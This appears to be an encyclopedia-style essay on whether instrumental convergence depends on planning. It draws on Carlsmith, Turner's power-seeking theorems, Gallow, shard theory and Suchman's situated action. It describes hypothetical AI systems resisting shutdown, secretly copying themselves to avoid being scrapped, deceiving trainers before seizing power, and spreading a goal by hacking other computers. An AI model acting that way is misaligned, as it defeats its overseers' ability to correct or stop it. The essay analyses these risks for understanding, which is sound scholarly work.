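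The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step back, so that it can attempt the same move repeatedly. It can press a red button and then try to have the move work at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a green button and try to have it work more than k times. The agent has little control over how often the move works, so if it is competent, it presses the button for the likelier outcome. If the move works nine times in ten, the best choice is green for every k up to 89 and red from 90 upwards. Someone who saw only which button the agent pressed for each k could infer that the move's chance of working is about 0.9.

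The theorem has an exception for agents that only ever have to bring about a result with their next action. Their behaviour may reveal nothing about these chances, even if they always act as well as possible. Richens and colleagues proved this too, so the exception is not just a gap in their method. Pengi and Herbert do not contradict the theorem, since each had a narrow set of built-in goals and could not be given others.

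Real agents will rarely meet the assumptions exactly. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in a small artificial world with 20 states, and every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. They could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from an agent that did well on average, and the model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough for the proof.

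Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a precise and fairly narrow sense, to mean information about what each action leads to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains this information about actions, but they do not show that the agent consults it or plans with it, as the Sokoban network seems to do.

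The theorem is also more compatible with Brooks's view than it may seem. His robots looked at the world to find out where things were, and the agent in the theorem does the same, since it always sees the present state. But it cannot learn just by looking what would happen if it acted. A robot that must reach many distant goals needs some knowledge of that kind, and Brooks's slogan does not explain where it would come from.

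### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning has kept the critics' idea that an agent should respond to its present situation, and it has proved compatible with plans and world models. It has made much less use of the idea that people often discover their goals while acting. The standard framework, which the theorems on power-seeking also use, consists of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and the reward is defined before the agent does anything. Whitehead and Ballard specify that experience can change their system's rule for choosing actions but not its reward function. A survey of later methods, *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), describes the reward signal, which the environment supplies, as the true measure of how well the agent is doing.

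The agent in the corridor can discover that one route to the fourth square is better than another, but not that it would rather be on the fifth, because a designer chose the fourth square when writing the reward function, R. Designers can reward an agent for novelty so that it looks for things to do without further instructions, but they are still choosing what to reward. Whether a trained agent comes to have reward as its goal is a separate question. Either way, the framework does not account for how someone who enters a bookshop to stay dry can come to want a novel.

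The framework also requires the designer to draw a line between the agent and its environment. This is sometimes easy, but Larkin's coffee makers relied on the pot and the filter to work out what to do next, and someone who writes a shopping list is storing a memory on paper. Writing on the list changes the agent's memory if the list is part of the agent, but is an action like any other if the list is part of the environment. A researcher can set up the problem either way, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. Other people are usually treated as part of the environment. In the basic framework, a colleague who steps aside to let the robot pass appears only in P, as part of the probability that moving forward will work.

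Some of the sharpest criticism of these assumptions comes from reinforcement learning researchers. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They think this makes it difficult to ask where an agent ends, or even to say precisely how a model-free agent differs from a model-based one. Abel later helped prove the world-model theorem, which includes a simple definition of an agent.

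They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning, and would rather study agents that keep adapting. Chapman made a similar complaint about planners in 1989, writing that they were built to solve problems, whereas Pengi was "designed to lead a life". By this standard, much of reinforcement learning is closer to the planners, since its agents often train until they play a game well and then stop learning.

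Of the assumptions they discuss, Abel and colleagues treat most gently the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the total of a single number. They cite a 2023 proof by Bowling and others that this is true of a set of preferences only if they satisfy five conditions. One is that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues doubt that this always makes sense. Someone may be unable to rank justice against happiness, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and still not regard them as equally good, but a designer who writes down a reward has to rank them anyway.

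They propose to keep rewards while remaining open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. This would let designers express more kinds of goal, but designers would still set most of them before learning starts. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw on evolution and theories of how life began. No designer wrote a reward function for the first living things, so an account of how they came to act for their own ends would have to explain where goals come from.

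## Whether instrumental convergence needs a planning agent

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever people had built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and called it instrumental convergence. Although both wrote about agents that choose means to ends, most of their argument holds even if Suchman was right about plans, because it concerns which means are useful and not how an agent comes to use them. Planning matters mainly for the prediction that a system will find useful means that its training never taught it.

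### The argument in premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He writes about power, by which he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. The three writers differ in detail, but all of them need something like these premises:

1. The system has a goal.
2. For most goals it might have, staying in operation and having more resources would make success more likely.
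3. The system tends to do what serves its goal.
4. It still does so in situations unlike those in its training, including ones where it could gain resources or stop people switching it off.
5. Neither the cost of doing so nor anything else the system cares about outweighs the benefit.

If all five hold, the system will tend to gain resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody intended it to.

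| Premise | What the system must have |
|---|---|
| It has a goal | Behaviour that reaches the same result despite disturbances |
| Survival and resources help with most goals | Nothing beyond a goal, since this is a claim about the world |
| It tends to do what serves its goal | Some way of sensing errors and correcting them, which even a gun-aiming servomechanism has |
| It still does so in new situations | A world model, or training that happens to carry over |
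| Nothing outweighs the benefit | A goal that lasts long enough for the means to pay off, and few competing concerns |

None of the premises requires the system to make a plan and then execute it. Carlsmith's wording seems to contradict this, because he limits his argument to systems capable of "agentic planning", which he defines as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He also requires "strategic awareness", meaning that the system's models are good enough to represent the consequences of gaining power.

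But his standard is looser than the definition suggests. A system qualifies if what it does is "close enough" to using a model of the world to select actions, or whole policies, by their results. It is close enough if we can predict its behaviour by thinking of it that way. It doesn't need to represent its objective explicitly, plan all the time, or have the same objective in all circumstances. AlphaGo and MuZero, which look ahead in board games, qualify, while a thermostat does not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies. It plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long periods but may not represent their long-term consequences.

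A robot that makes a new plan after every step and never completes one would meet this standard. Carlsmith also accepts that people often act without planning, as when they pull a hand away from a hot stove. His condition therefore requires foresight, and Suchman's arguments about how much a plan leaves unspecified do not count against it.

In a footnote, he sketches a version of the argument that does not mention planning. Suppose a system's behaviour has brought about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated circumstances. If we expect that behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, and power would help to bring about the outcome there, then we should expect the system to seek power there. He points out that the argument depends heavily on whether the behaviour carries over. A system whose training rewarded results and selected against every visible attempt to gain power may have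 learned to get results in other ways. He thinks the argument is strongest if the system develops something like planning.

### The navigator's boat

The Trukese navigator in Suchman's preface has a destination but no charted course. In the passage she quotes, his effort goes into "doing whatever is necessary to reach the objective". He needs a sound boat, drinking water and a crew as much as a navigator with a chart does. A leak or a rival who takes the boat could stop either of them. All of this is true whether they are sailing to trade, fish or attend a wedding.

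He can adopt some of these means without predicting anything. For example, he bails when he sees water rising in the hull. But to seal the hull before he leaves, when nothing is leaking yet, he must either foresee the leak or follow a custom that spread because unsealed canoes sank. Such a custom works well against familiar dangers but won't help him with one that nobody has met before.

An improviser may have more use for general-purpose resources than a planner does. A navigator who knows how long the voyage will take can load exactly enough water, while one who expects surprises will want spare water, rope and timber, which are useful in many kinds of trouble. This is only a tendency, since some improvisers would prefer to travel light and rely on what they find. But Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and Suchman's view that nobody fully anticipates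 their circumstances is a good reason to keep options open.

### Three rooms and a cupboard

Some researchers dismissed warnings about power-seeking machines as a projection of human instincts onto software. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responded with theorems, within the standard framework of reinforcement learning, about which policies are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment.

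A small example shows how the theorems work. A cleaning robot stands in a hallway. If it goes into a cupboard, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes through a door, it reaches a landing, and from there it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the library or the workshop.

Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a random value for each of the four final places, independently and from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each place is equally likely to get the highest value, so the cupboard is best with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4, the best place is beyond the door and the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If there were 99 rooms beyond the door, that probability would be 99/100.

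Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that does not rely on random draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. The highest value goes to the cupboard in 6 of these and to one of the rooms in 18. The same kind of counting works in much larger environments. If one choice leads to all the outcomes of another, or to copies of them, plus further outcomes, then more of the possible rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice. The exact theorem has other conditions, mostly to ensure that the two sets of outcomes are separate.

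In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends on a single unchanging screen when a ghost kills the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

These results are for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The tendency to avoid shutdown is weaker in an agent that cares less about the future. Suppose that the robot in the hallway discounts later rewards by γ, that the landing has a value L of its own, and that M is the value of the best room. The robot should avoid the cupboard if the cupboard's value is less than

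(1 − γ)L + γM

If all the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the average of that expression. L averages 1/2, and M, the highest of three draws, averages 3/4, so the probability is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4.

| Discount γ | Probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the next step counts) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.95 | 73.75% |
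| Approaching 1 | Approaching 75% |

Carlsmith likewise thinks short-term objectives would reduce power-seeking but expects people to want systems that can manage long-term projects such as running a factory.

The argument so far does not depend on how the robot makes its choice. If the library has the highest value, robots of very different designs could follow the optimal policy.

| Robot | Why it goes to the library | What happens if the kitchen becomes the best room |
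|---|---|---|
| A planner with a world model | It predicts where each route leads and compares the values | It changes course as soon as it has the new values |
| A model-free learner | It has tried every route many times, and its estimates are highest for the route to the library | It has to try the routes again |
| A fixed circuit | An engineer worked out the best policy and wired it in | The engineer has to rewire it |

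All of these robots stay out of the cupboard before and after the change. The theorems apply to the policy itself, so they cover machines like Pengi as well as those like Shakey. But the learner must have gone into the cupboard during training, and somebody must have switched it on again afterwards. Otherwise, it would have no good estimate of what going in is worth.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

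Turner and colleagues also formally define the power of a state, which is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the values are drawn uniformly, the cupboard has a power of 0.5 and the landing 0.75.

An agent does not always do better by moving to a state with more power. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 0.75 or one with about 0.67, but the move to the higher-power state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 and is otherwise a detour. Similarly, someone walking to the next village has no reason to go through the airport, even though they could reach far more places from there. The numerical example also appears in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

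How much power an agent has in practice also depends on what it knows. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions and two branches. The left branch has two outcomes, both easy to reach. The right branch has three, but two of them each require one particular action that an agent would almost certainly never find by trial and error. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that is still learning does better on the left. An agent with a good world model could know about options it had never tried.

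Turner and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions. In difficult environments, trained policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Designers also try to write good reward functions rather than drawing them at random. A designer who wants a robot to enter its cupboard when asked will look for a reward function from the minority that favours doing so. The 3/4 figure is therefore not the probability that a real robot will resist shutdown. They say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, though they warn that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to write.

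Turner gave a further reason for caution in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained system need not end up wanting reward. If he is right, the best policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to the policy that training will produce. In the same year, he and Prasad Tadepalli published a theorem that did not assume optimal behaviour. It applies to any retargetable decision procedure, which roughly means one that would be redirected towards other outcomes by changing some setting, such as its goal. The theorem therefore covers improvisers and mediocre planners, but it still counts possible settings and doesn't identify the ones that training will produce.

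### Strategies that training never rewarded

Critics of the planning model have their strongest case in new situations. Suppose a company decides to scrap its robot next year, and the robot could keep its program running by secretly copying it to a computer in another building. Nothing like this came up in training. A model-free learner has no particular reason to prefer copying itself to any other unusual action, and it can't learn to do so by trial and error because the company will scrap it only once. A planner could predict that a copy would keep it running.

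A critic can therefore say that the most alarming predictions, such as years of deception followed by a seizure of power, require planning. The agent has to predict where an unfamiliar course of action will lead, even if it doesn't follow its plan rigidly. Without such predictions, it will learn only the means that training has rewarded.

An experiment at OpenAI that Carlsmith discusses fits this claim. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received a reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, so the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

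The agents therefore learned to control resources without any direct reward for doing so. This is good evidence that convergent means can emerge even if designers do not program them in. But the agents learned these strategies through repeated play, and Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning they did. He also notes that the experiment seems to have tested whether agents would learn to use tools, so nobody was trying to discourage them from seizing resources.

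An agent without foresight can also keep using a means after it stops helping. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which evolving agents could hide from predators in trees. The agents became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve to death rather than leave them. A planner that wanted to survive would have left to look for food.

The critic's point is less reassuring for very capable systems. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan without a built-in planner. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of distant goals must contain a world model. Carlsmith expects systems to plan mainly because planning is so useful. It helps with many jobs people want done, like developing a product or designing an experiment, because they allow few chances to learn from failure.

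He is cautious about this prediction too, because people have often wrongly argued that AI would need some human ability to do a task. His example is self-driving cars, which one might have expected to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but which had little of it in 2021.

A system can also use other people's foresight. Sailors who seal a hull by custom benefit from what earlier sailors learned, and a system trained on human writing can learn strategies that people devised and wrote down. It could then try a strategy that its training never rewarded, without having worked out why the strategy succeeds.

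A system with foresight may still not use it to seek power. Its training might teach it not to consider such options, just as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith isn't confident in this comparison, because murder seldom helps people get what they want, so they lose little by ignoring it. To stay safe in this way, a system would have to understand power, have goals that power would serve, and still consistently leave it out of its planning. He calls this "a delicate dance" but doesn't rule it out.

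### When useful means are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and still finds the argument for convergence weak. He thinks Bostrom conflated the claim that power and resources would be useful for an agent to have with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow observes that he could do more of what he wants if he were a billionaire, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail.

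The same is true of a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or develop new technology, the milk would arrive later.

To find out how common such cases are, Gallow assumes that the agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices become more likely than they would be by chance. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping the same desires, and choices that allow more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

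The robot in the hallway could survive without having a later choice. Suppose the landing has a lift that takes the robot to one of the three rooms at random. Going through the door is now worth the average of the three rooms' values. If we draw the values from a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, this average is as likely to be below the cupboard's value as above it. The probability that survival is the better choice falls from 3/4 to 1/2 because the robot can still reach any of the three rooms but cannot pick the best one.

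The lift also shows why chance tends to be unattractive. If the robot could go straight to any room, it would never do better by taking the lift, because the average value of the rooms cannot be higher than the value of the best one. Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent with a similar choice between bringing about any outcome for certain and taking a gamble that might lead to any of them.

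Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that keeping options open tends to be rational, but disagrees with them about whether to call this power. He points out that having more options can be a disadvantage, because choosing takes longer and other people may resent an agent that has so many. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

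One reply is that a very capable system could gain power easily. Carlsmith notes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Gallow answers similar replies by saying that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, which we are assumed not to know. That answer works for desires drawn at random. But people give machines tasks, and for most tasks the main drawbacks are time, effort and the risk of failure, all of which greater ability usually reduces.

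For the same reason, the milk example supports convergence a little more than it seems to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The same is true of milk, so the robot has a reason to keep running until the milk arrives, though not to accumulate money. A task that lasts for years, such as managing a factory, gives it a reason to do both.

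Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation, and that an agent may want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They give the example of states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for power to "promote" a goal, and argues that existing philosophical accounts of promotion do not support dangerous convergence.

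Even the bias towards keeping the same desires has exceptions and critics. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button restores its original goal. The agent best achieves that original goal by letting its goal change.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. A defender of convergence could answer that an agent might resist the change beforehand if it cares about the goal's outcome and can predict that nobody will pursue that outcome afterwards. Such resistance would be natural whether or not rationality requires it.

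### Goals that last from one task to the next

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on an online forum, raises a separate doubt about whether AI systems will have lasting goals. It begins with a rat that has learned to walk three steps and push a lever for food. If the rat starts six steps away, it will probably walk six steps and push the lever, so it makes sense to predict its behaviour by treating it as having a goal. The author expects AI systems to have goals in this sense, because people want systems that can get round obstacles to complete a task.

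The author argues against a stronger assumption called consequentialist planning. The assumption is that training will by default give a system preferences about the state of the world that stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current training episode, and that the system will then choose the outputs it judges will best satisfy those preferences.

Two well-known stories about AI takeover depend on the system acquiring a certain kind of preference. In Evan Hubinger's, a system develops a lasting goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. In Ajeya Cotra's, a system comes to value reward for its own sake and eventually takes control of the supply. "Situated Action and Plans" argues that neither preference would help the system much in training, so we need some independent reason to expect either one.

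A capable assistant might instead take its goals from the requests it receives. If someone asks it to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, it sets reminders for sensible times. If someone then asks it to investigate a scientific question, it plans the investigation. It thinks ahead in both cases and responds to requests in the same way, but it has no single state of the world that it always tries to bring about.

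While working on the meeting, such an assistant might gain something by protecting that goal against interference, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. The author compares this with robbing a badly guarded bank. The money would be useful, but a person may decide against the robbery because of everything else they value. Gallow similarly distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing.

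Despite the assumption's name, this objection differs from Suchman's. She doubted that plans control what people do, whereas the essay's author accepts that AI systems will plan but doubts that they will have one lasting goal to plan for.

The author answers several replies, including one from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On the author's reading, Yudkowsky holds that any system that reliably does useful work must select its actions by some criterion, and that a coherent criterion amounts to a utility function over outcomes. The author agrees that there must be a criterion, but thinks it could be "do what the user asks, within certain standards of conduct". An observer can always find some utility function that fits a system's behaviour, but the system might not be optimising it.

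A commenter objected that harmlessness is already a lasting preference about outcomes, because a system that avoids causing harm under any prompt cares about what happens after the current episode. The author replied that a concept of harm might only filter the options the system considers, so that it never represents a harmless world as a goal. The commenter saw no important difference between filtering out harmful options and preferring harmless results.

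However, a system that wants as little harm as possible in the world has a reason to seek power, since power would help it stop other people from doing harm. This reason does not apply to a system that merely refuses to do harm itself.

Another commenter argued that a takeover does not require lasting goals. A system that wanted only to do well in the current episode might build a second system that had lasting goals. Or a typo in a prompt might set one copy of a system to making as many paperclips as possible. That copy could hack into other computers and give the same prompt to new copies of itself. The goal would then last because each copy passed it on, even though training had never given the system a lasting goal.

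This reply is strong against anyone who relies on short episodes alone. It is weaker when the assistant has dependable standards of conduct, because the faulty prompt would have to defeat those standards as well as supply the goal. "Situated Action and Plans" does not claim that rejecting consequentialist planning makes AI safe, and its discussion accepts that some risks do not depend on such planning.

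A user could also ask for something that takes years. The author allows, for example, that a prompt might give an assistant the long-term goal of helping a company stay profitable. While the request stands, the assistant has a reason to keep running and to hold on to money. It may still accept shutdown when asked, but that will depend on its standards of conduct, since being switched off would not help the company stay profitable.

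## Whether goals come before action, and whose goals they are

An assistant that takes its goals from requests depends on people knowing what to ask for. Suchman doubted that people generally know this in advance. She also thought that observers supply some of the purpose they find in other people's behaviour. These doubts are a more basic challenge to the argument about convergent means than her criticism of plans is, because that argument assumes an agent that already has a goal.

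### Finding out what you were looking for

In the thesis, she used the example of travelling to work. She thought this more deliberate than driving a car, but so dependent on the day's circumstances that people don't usually consider alternatives until they are already under way. Often they find out only then what they could bring about, and so what they would like to bring about.

Suppose a woman wants to rent a two-bedroom flat near the station. On Friday she would say she prefers that to a one-bedroom flat with a garden. On Saturday, with an hour to fill between appointments, she views a garden flat, sits on the back step in the sun, and takes it. A month later she tells her friends she had been looking for a garden all along.

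A utility function has to give each of these flats a number, but no fixed pair of numbers fits both days, because the station flat needs the higher one on Friday and the garden flat needs it on Saturday. There may also have been no fact on Friday about how much she would like that garden, in which case the garden flat's number didn't exist yet. Somebody can work out a function afterwards that makes the whole search look rational. Suchman granted that this is always possible, but thought it "says more about the nature of our analyses" than about what people did.

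A defender of utility functions can answer that the woman liked gardens on Friday but didn't know it. Suppose the station flat is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would love having a garden, making the other flat worth 10, and a 70 per cent chance that she would hardly use it, making that flat worth 2.

| What she does | If she loves gardens (30%) | If she doesn't (70%) | Average |
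|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the station flat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the garden flat without seeing it | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Views the garden flat, then chooses | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |

Her utility function doesn't change between Friday and Saturday. She prefers the station flat until she sees the garden, learns something about herself and switches. The calculation also predicts that she will go and look if the viewing lowers her utility by less than 1.5.

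This works only if the possibility had occurred to her. If she had never thought of gardens, she had no 30 per cent to put into the calculation, and an observer who adds the figure later is reconstructing her reasons in the way Suchman described.

Some evidence suggests that people form preferences as well as uncover ones they already had. In a study reported in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. In a few trials, they used sleight of hand to swap in the other picture. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. In later work, people who chose again from the same pair tended to favour the face they had been told was their choice.

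The experiments used photographs on cards, which people care little about, whereas a tenant would notice if the agent gave her the keys to the wrong flat. The experiments still support Suchman's argument in a way she didn't offer herself, because they show people sincerely reporting a purpose they never had and then acting on it.

### A goal too vague to finish

Another reply is that the woman's goal, a pleasant place to live, was the same on both days and only the details changed. This is a fair description of many searches, and it resembles Bratman's point that people keep a broad intention while they revise the means. But the description becomes less informative as it gets more general. "Something she would like" fits any flat she might have taken, so no one could have used it to predict which one she would take.

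The same difficulty arises for machines with supposedly simple goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Petsas points out that this machine would first have to settle what counts as a paperclip. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening, presumably because it would have to leave people around to use them. Its designers could tell it to make things like a sample, but they would then have to specify whether "like" refers to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Petsas concludes that designers cannot specify all the detail that even a slightly abstract goal requires.

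This is a good objection to the idea that someone could program a complete goal in advance. It is less effective against a system that learns from examples, which can acquire a workable concept of a paperclip that no one wrote down. Some means are also useful before the details of a goal are settled. For example, a machine can identify factories and electricity as useful for making paperclips before it determines whether plastic ones count.

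### Whether an agent would protect a goal it expects to lose

A woman who wants a flat near the station on Friday saves for a deposit, and her savings are just as useful when she later decides on a flat with a garden. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want has good reason to gather flexible resources, as does the navigator who expects surprises. On this point, the claim that goals form during action supports the case for convergent means, which are useful for many different goals.

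The argument does more to weaken the prediction that agents will protect their goals from change. The woman would not pay to avoid viewing the garden flat, though the viewing might change what she wants, but she would refuse a drug that made her love damp basements. She regards the viewing as learning and the drug as interference. An agent that sees its present goals as provisional may welcome some corrections, while one that sees them as final would have a reason to resist every change. To predict whether an agent will resist a change, we would need to know how it regards its goals as well as what they are.

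Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people and other animals form and revise their ultimate goals as well as the steps towards them. People currently set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination and lets it choose the lanes. But the concept of an agent doesn't require this, and built-in responses make an agent less able to adapt. A company that wants a more flexible system may therefore have a reason to let it revise more of its own goals.

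Others see a sharper difference between machines and living things. The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes preset objectives, which don't include the system's own survival, from the goals of evolved creatures, which include staying alive and resisting interference. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues similarly that training selects for doing tasks well, not for persisting, so survival drives need not appear by default. This is a good reason not to expect a language model to fear death as an animal does, but any unfinished task still gives a system a reason to keep operating.

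### Dispositions that wait for an occasion

Some alignment researchers doubt that training produces a single goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens habits such as grabbing any rubbish in front of it. Even if the robot later finds out about the button and could press it, it may have no interest in doing so, because no reward has ever strengthened that inclination.

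Turner did not rule out that a trained system could come to have reward as a goal. His argument is weakest for systems that plan by predicting reward. MuZero, for example, learns to predict how well each line of play will turn out and searches for the best one. It chooses moves for their predicted success, even if training has also given it habits.

Later in 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope extended the idea to people in *The shard theory of human values*. A shard is a disposition that past rewards built up and certain situations activate. In their example, a baby happens to taste juice and enjoys it, which strengthens whatever led to the taste, such as reaching for a pouch in view. As the child learns more about the world, the same disposition begins to favour plans, such as walking to the kitchen where the juice is.

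Turner and Pope think shard theory explains why people's values seem to vary with their surroundings. Many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them but give nothing to save one far away. In their view, people learned to care about children when children were present, so the sight of a child activates that concern, while a charity's letter hardly does.

Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. The network therefore had at least two goals, and its surroundings affected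 which one it pursued.

Turner and Pope seem not to have drawn on Suchman; they argued from reinforcement learning and neuroscience, in reply to other writers on alignment. Like her, they think that what people try to do depends on their situation, but they attribute this to dispositions formed earlier. On their account, the woman on the back step may have been fond of gardens since childhood, and this one triggered that fondness. In that case, her choice was a discovery after all. Their account also supplies the kind of mechanism that Suchman left unspecified.

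One objection is that dispositions of this kind can work against each other and waste resources. Suppose a shopping assistant pays £5 to speed up an order whenever the customer mentions a deadline, and £5 to slow it down again whenever the customer mentions the budget. A customer who mentions each three times will be £30 poorer, with the order unchanged. A system or developer that noticed this would have a reason to settle on a consistent ranking of speed against money. Critics of shard theory expect capable systems to go through many such repairs and end up with something close to a utility function.

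There is pressure towards consistency, but only where an inconsistency does enough harm for somebody to notice. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that calculating how to maximise a utility function is intractable, so anything physical that pushes towards a goal will do so imperfectly. The article calls such things, including people, pseudo-agents. As a weaker example, it describes a body run by a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. These reflexes might make some outcome much more likely without the system ever looking for new ways to achieve it or trying to become more consistent.

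Such a system could still be dangerous in familiar surroundings if its reflexes happened to include holding on to resources. But it lacks the readiness to take any effective opportunity, and the more alarming predictions about AI depend on that readiness.

When shards can plan, having several goals does not reduce the use of general means. Somebody who cares about gardens, chess and their nephews at different times of day needs money for all of them. Having several goals may reduce how far the person goes to get such means, because each concern has to leave room for the others.

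If training produces dispositions, then those that restrain a system are as important as those that drive it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that, for AI systems that follow instructions, the most important motivation is to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that a system with this motivation can be strange in many other ways without becoming dangerous. But a disposition to refuse that formed in one kind of situation may not operate in another, just as the maze network's mouse sometimes ignored the cheese.

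### A counsellor who answered at random

Suchman also questions how we know what anyone's purposes are. Her main evidence came from an experiment that Garfinkel published in 1967 to demonstrate the documentary method. He recruited ten undergraduates for what he described as research into alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The student unplugged the intercom after each answer and recorded what they made of it.

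The students took the counsellor's answers as advice, although the counsellor was an experimenter and the answers had been fixed beforehand using a table of random numbers. One student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study. The answer was no, and he commented that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study. Suchman points out that the student credited the counsellor with a thought that was already in his own question.

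When an answer contradicted an earlier one, students supposed that the counsellor had since learned more and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. Sometimes they reinterpreted the earlier answers, or decided that their question had meant something other than they first thought. The advice became more elaborate with each exchange.

The experiment shows that a series of actions can seem to express a coherent purpose when no purpose guided the choice of any of them. It doesn't show that people find purposes everywhere, because the students had been misled about whom they were talking to, and it is reasonable to look for sense in what a counsellor says.

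Suchman used the result to explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. Weizenbaum suspected that the program's apparent intelligence came from the people who used it. Garfinkel's students had likewise supplied the apparent intelligence themselves, from responses that gave them even less to interpret.

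She wrote that in ordinary life people attribute purposes without difficulty and well enough for what they need. She denied only that they can ever establish someone's intention once and for all.

### When attributing a goal works

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs, desires and goals is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing them to it.

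In Dennett's example, a Martian who knows the position of every atom competes with an ordinary person to predict what will happen after a telephone call. On the phone with her husband, a woman says that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to get a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that anyone could do it without one. Dennett thought that the Martian, despite knowing the physics, was missing a real pattern in what people do.

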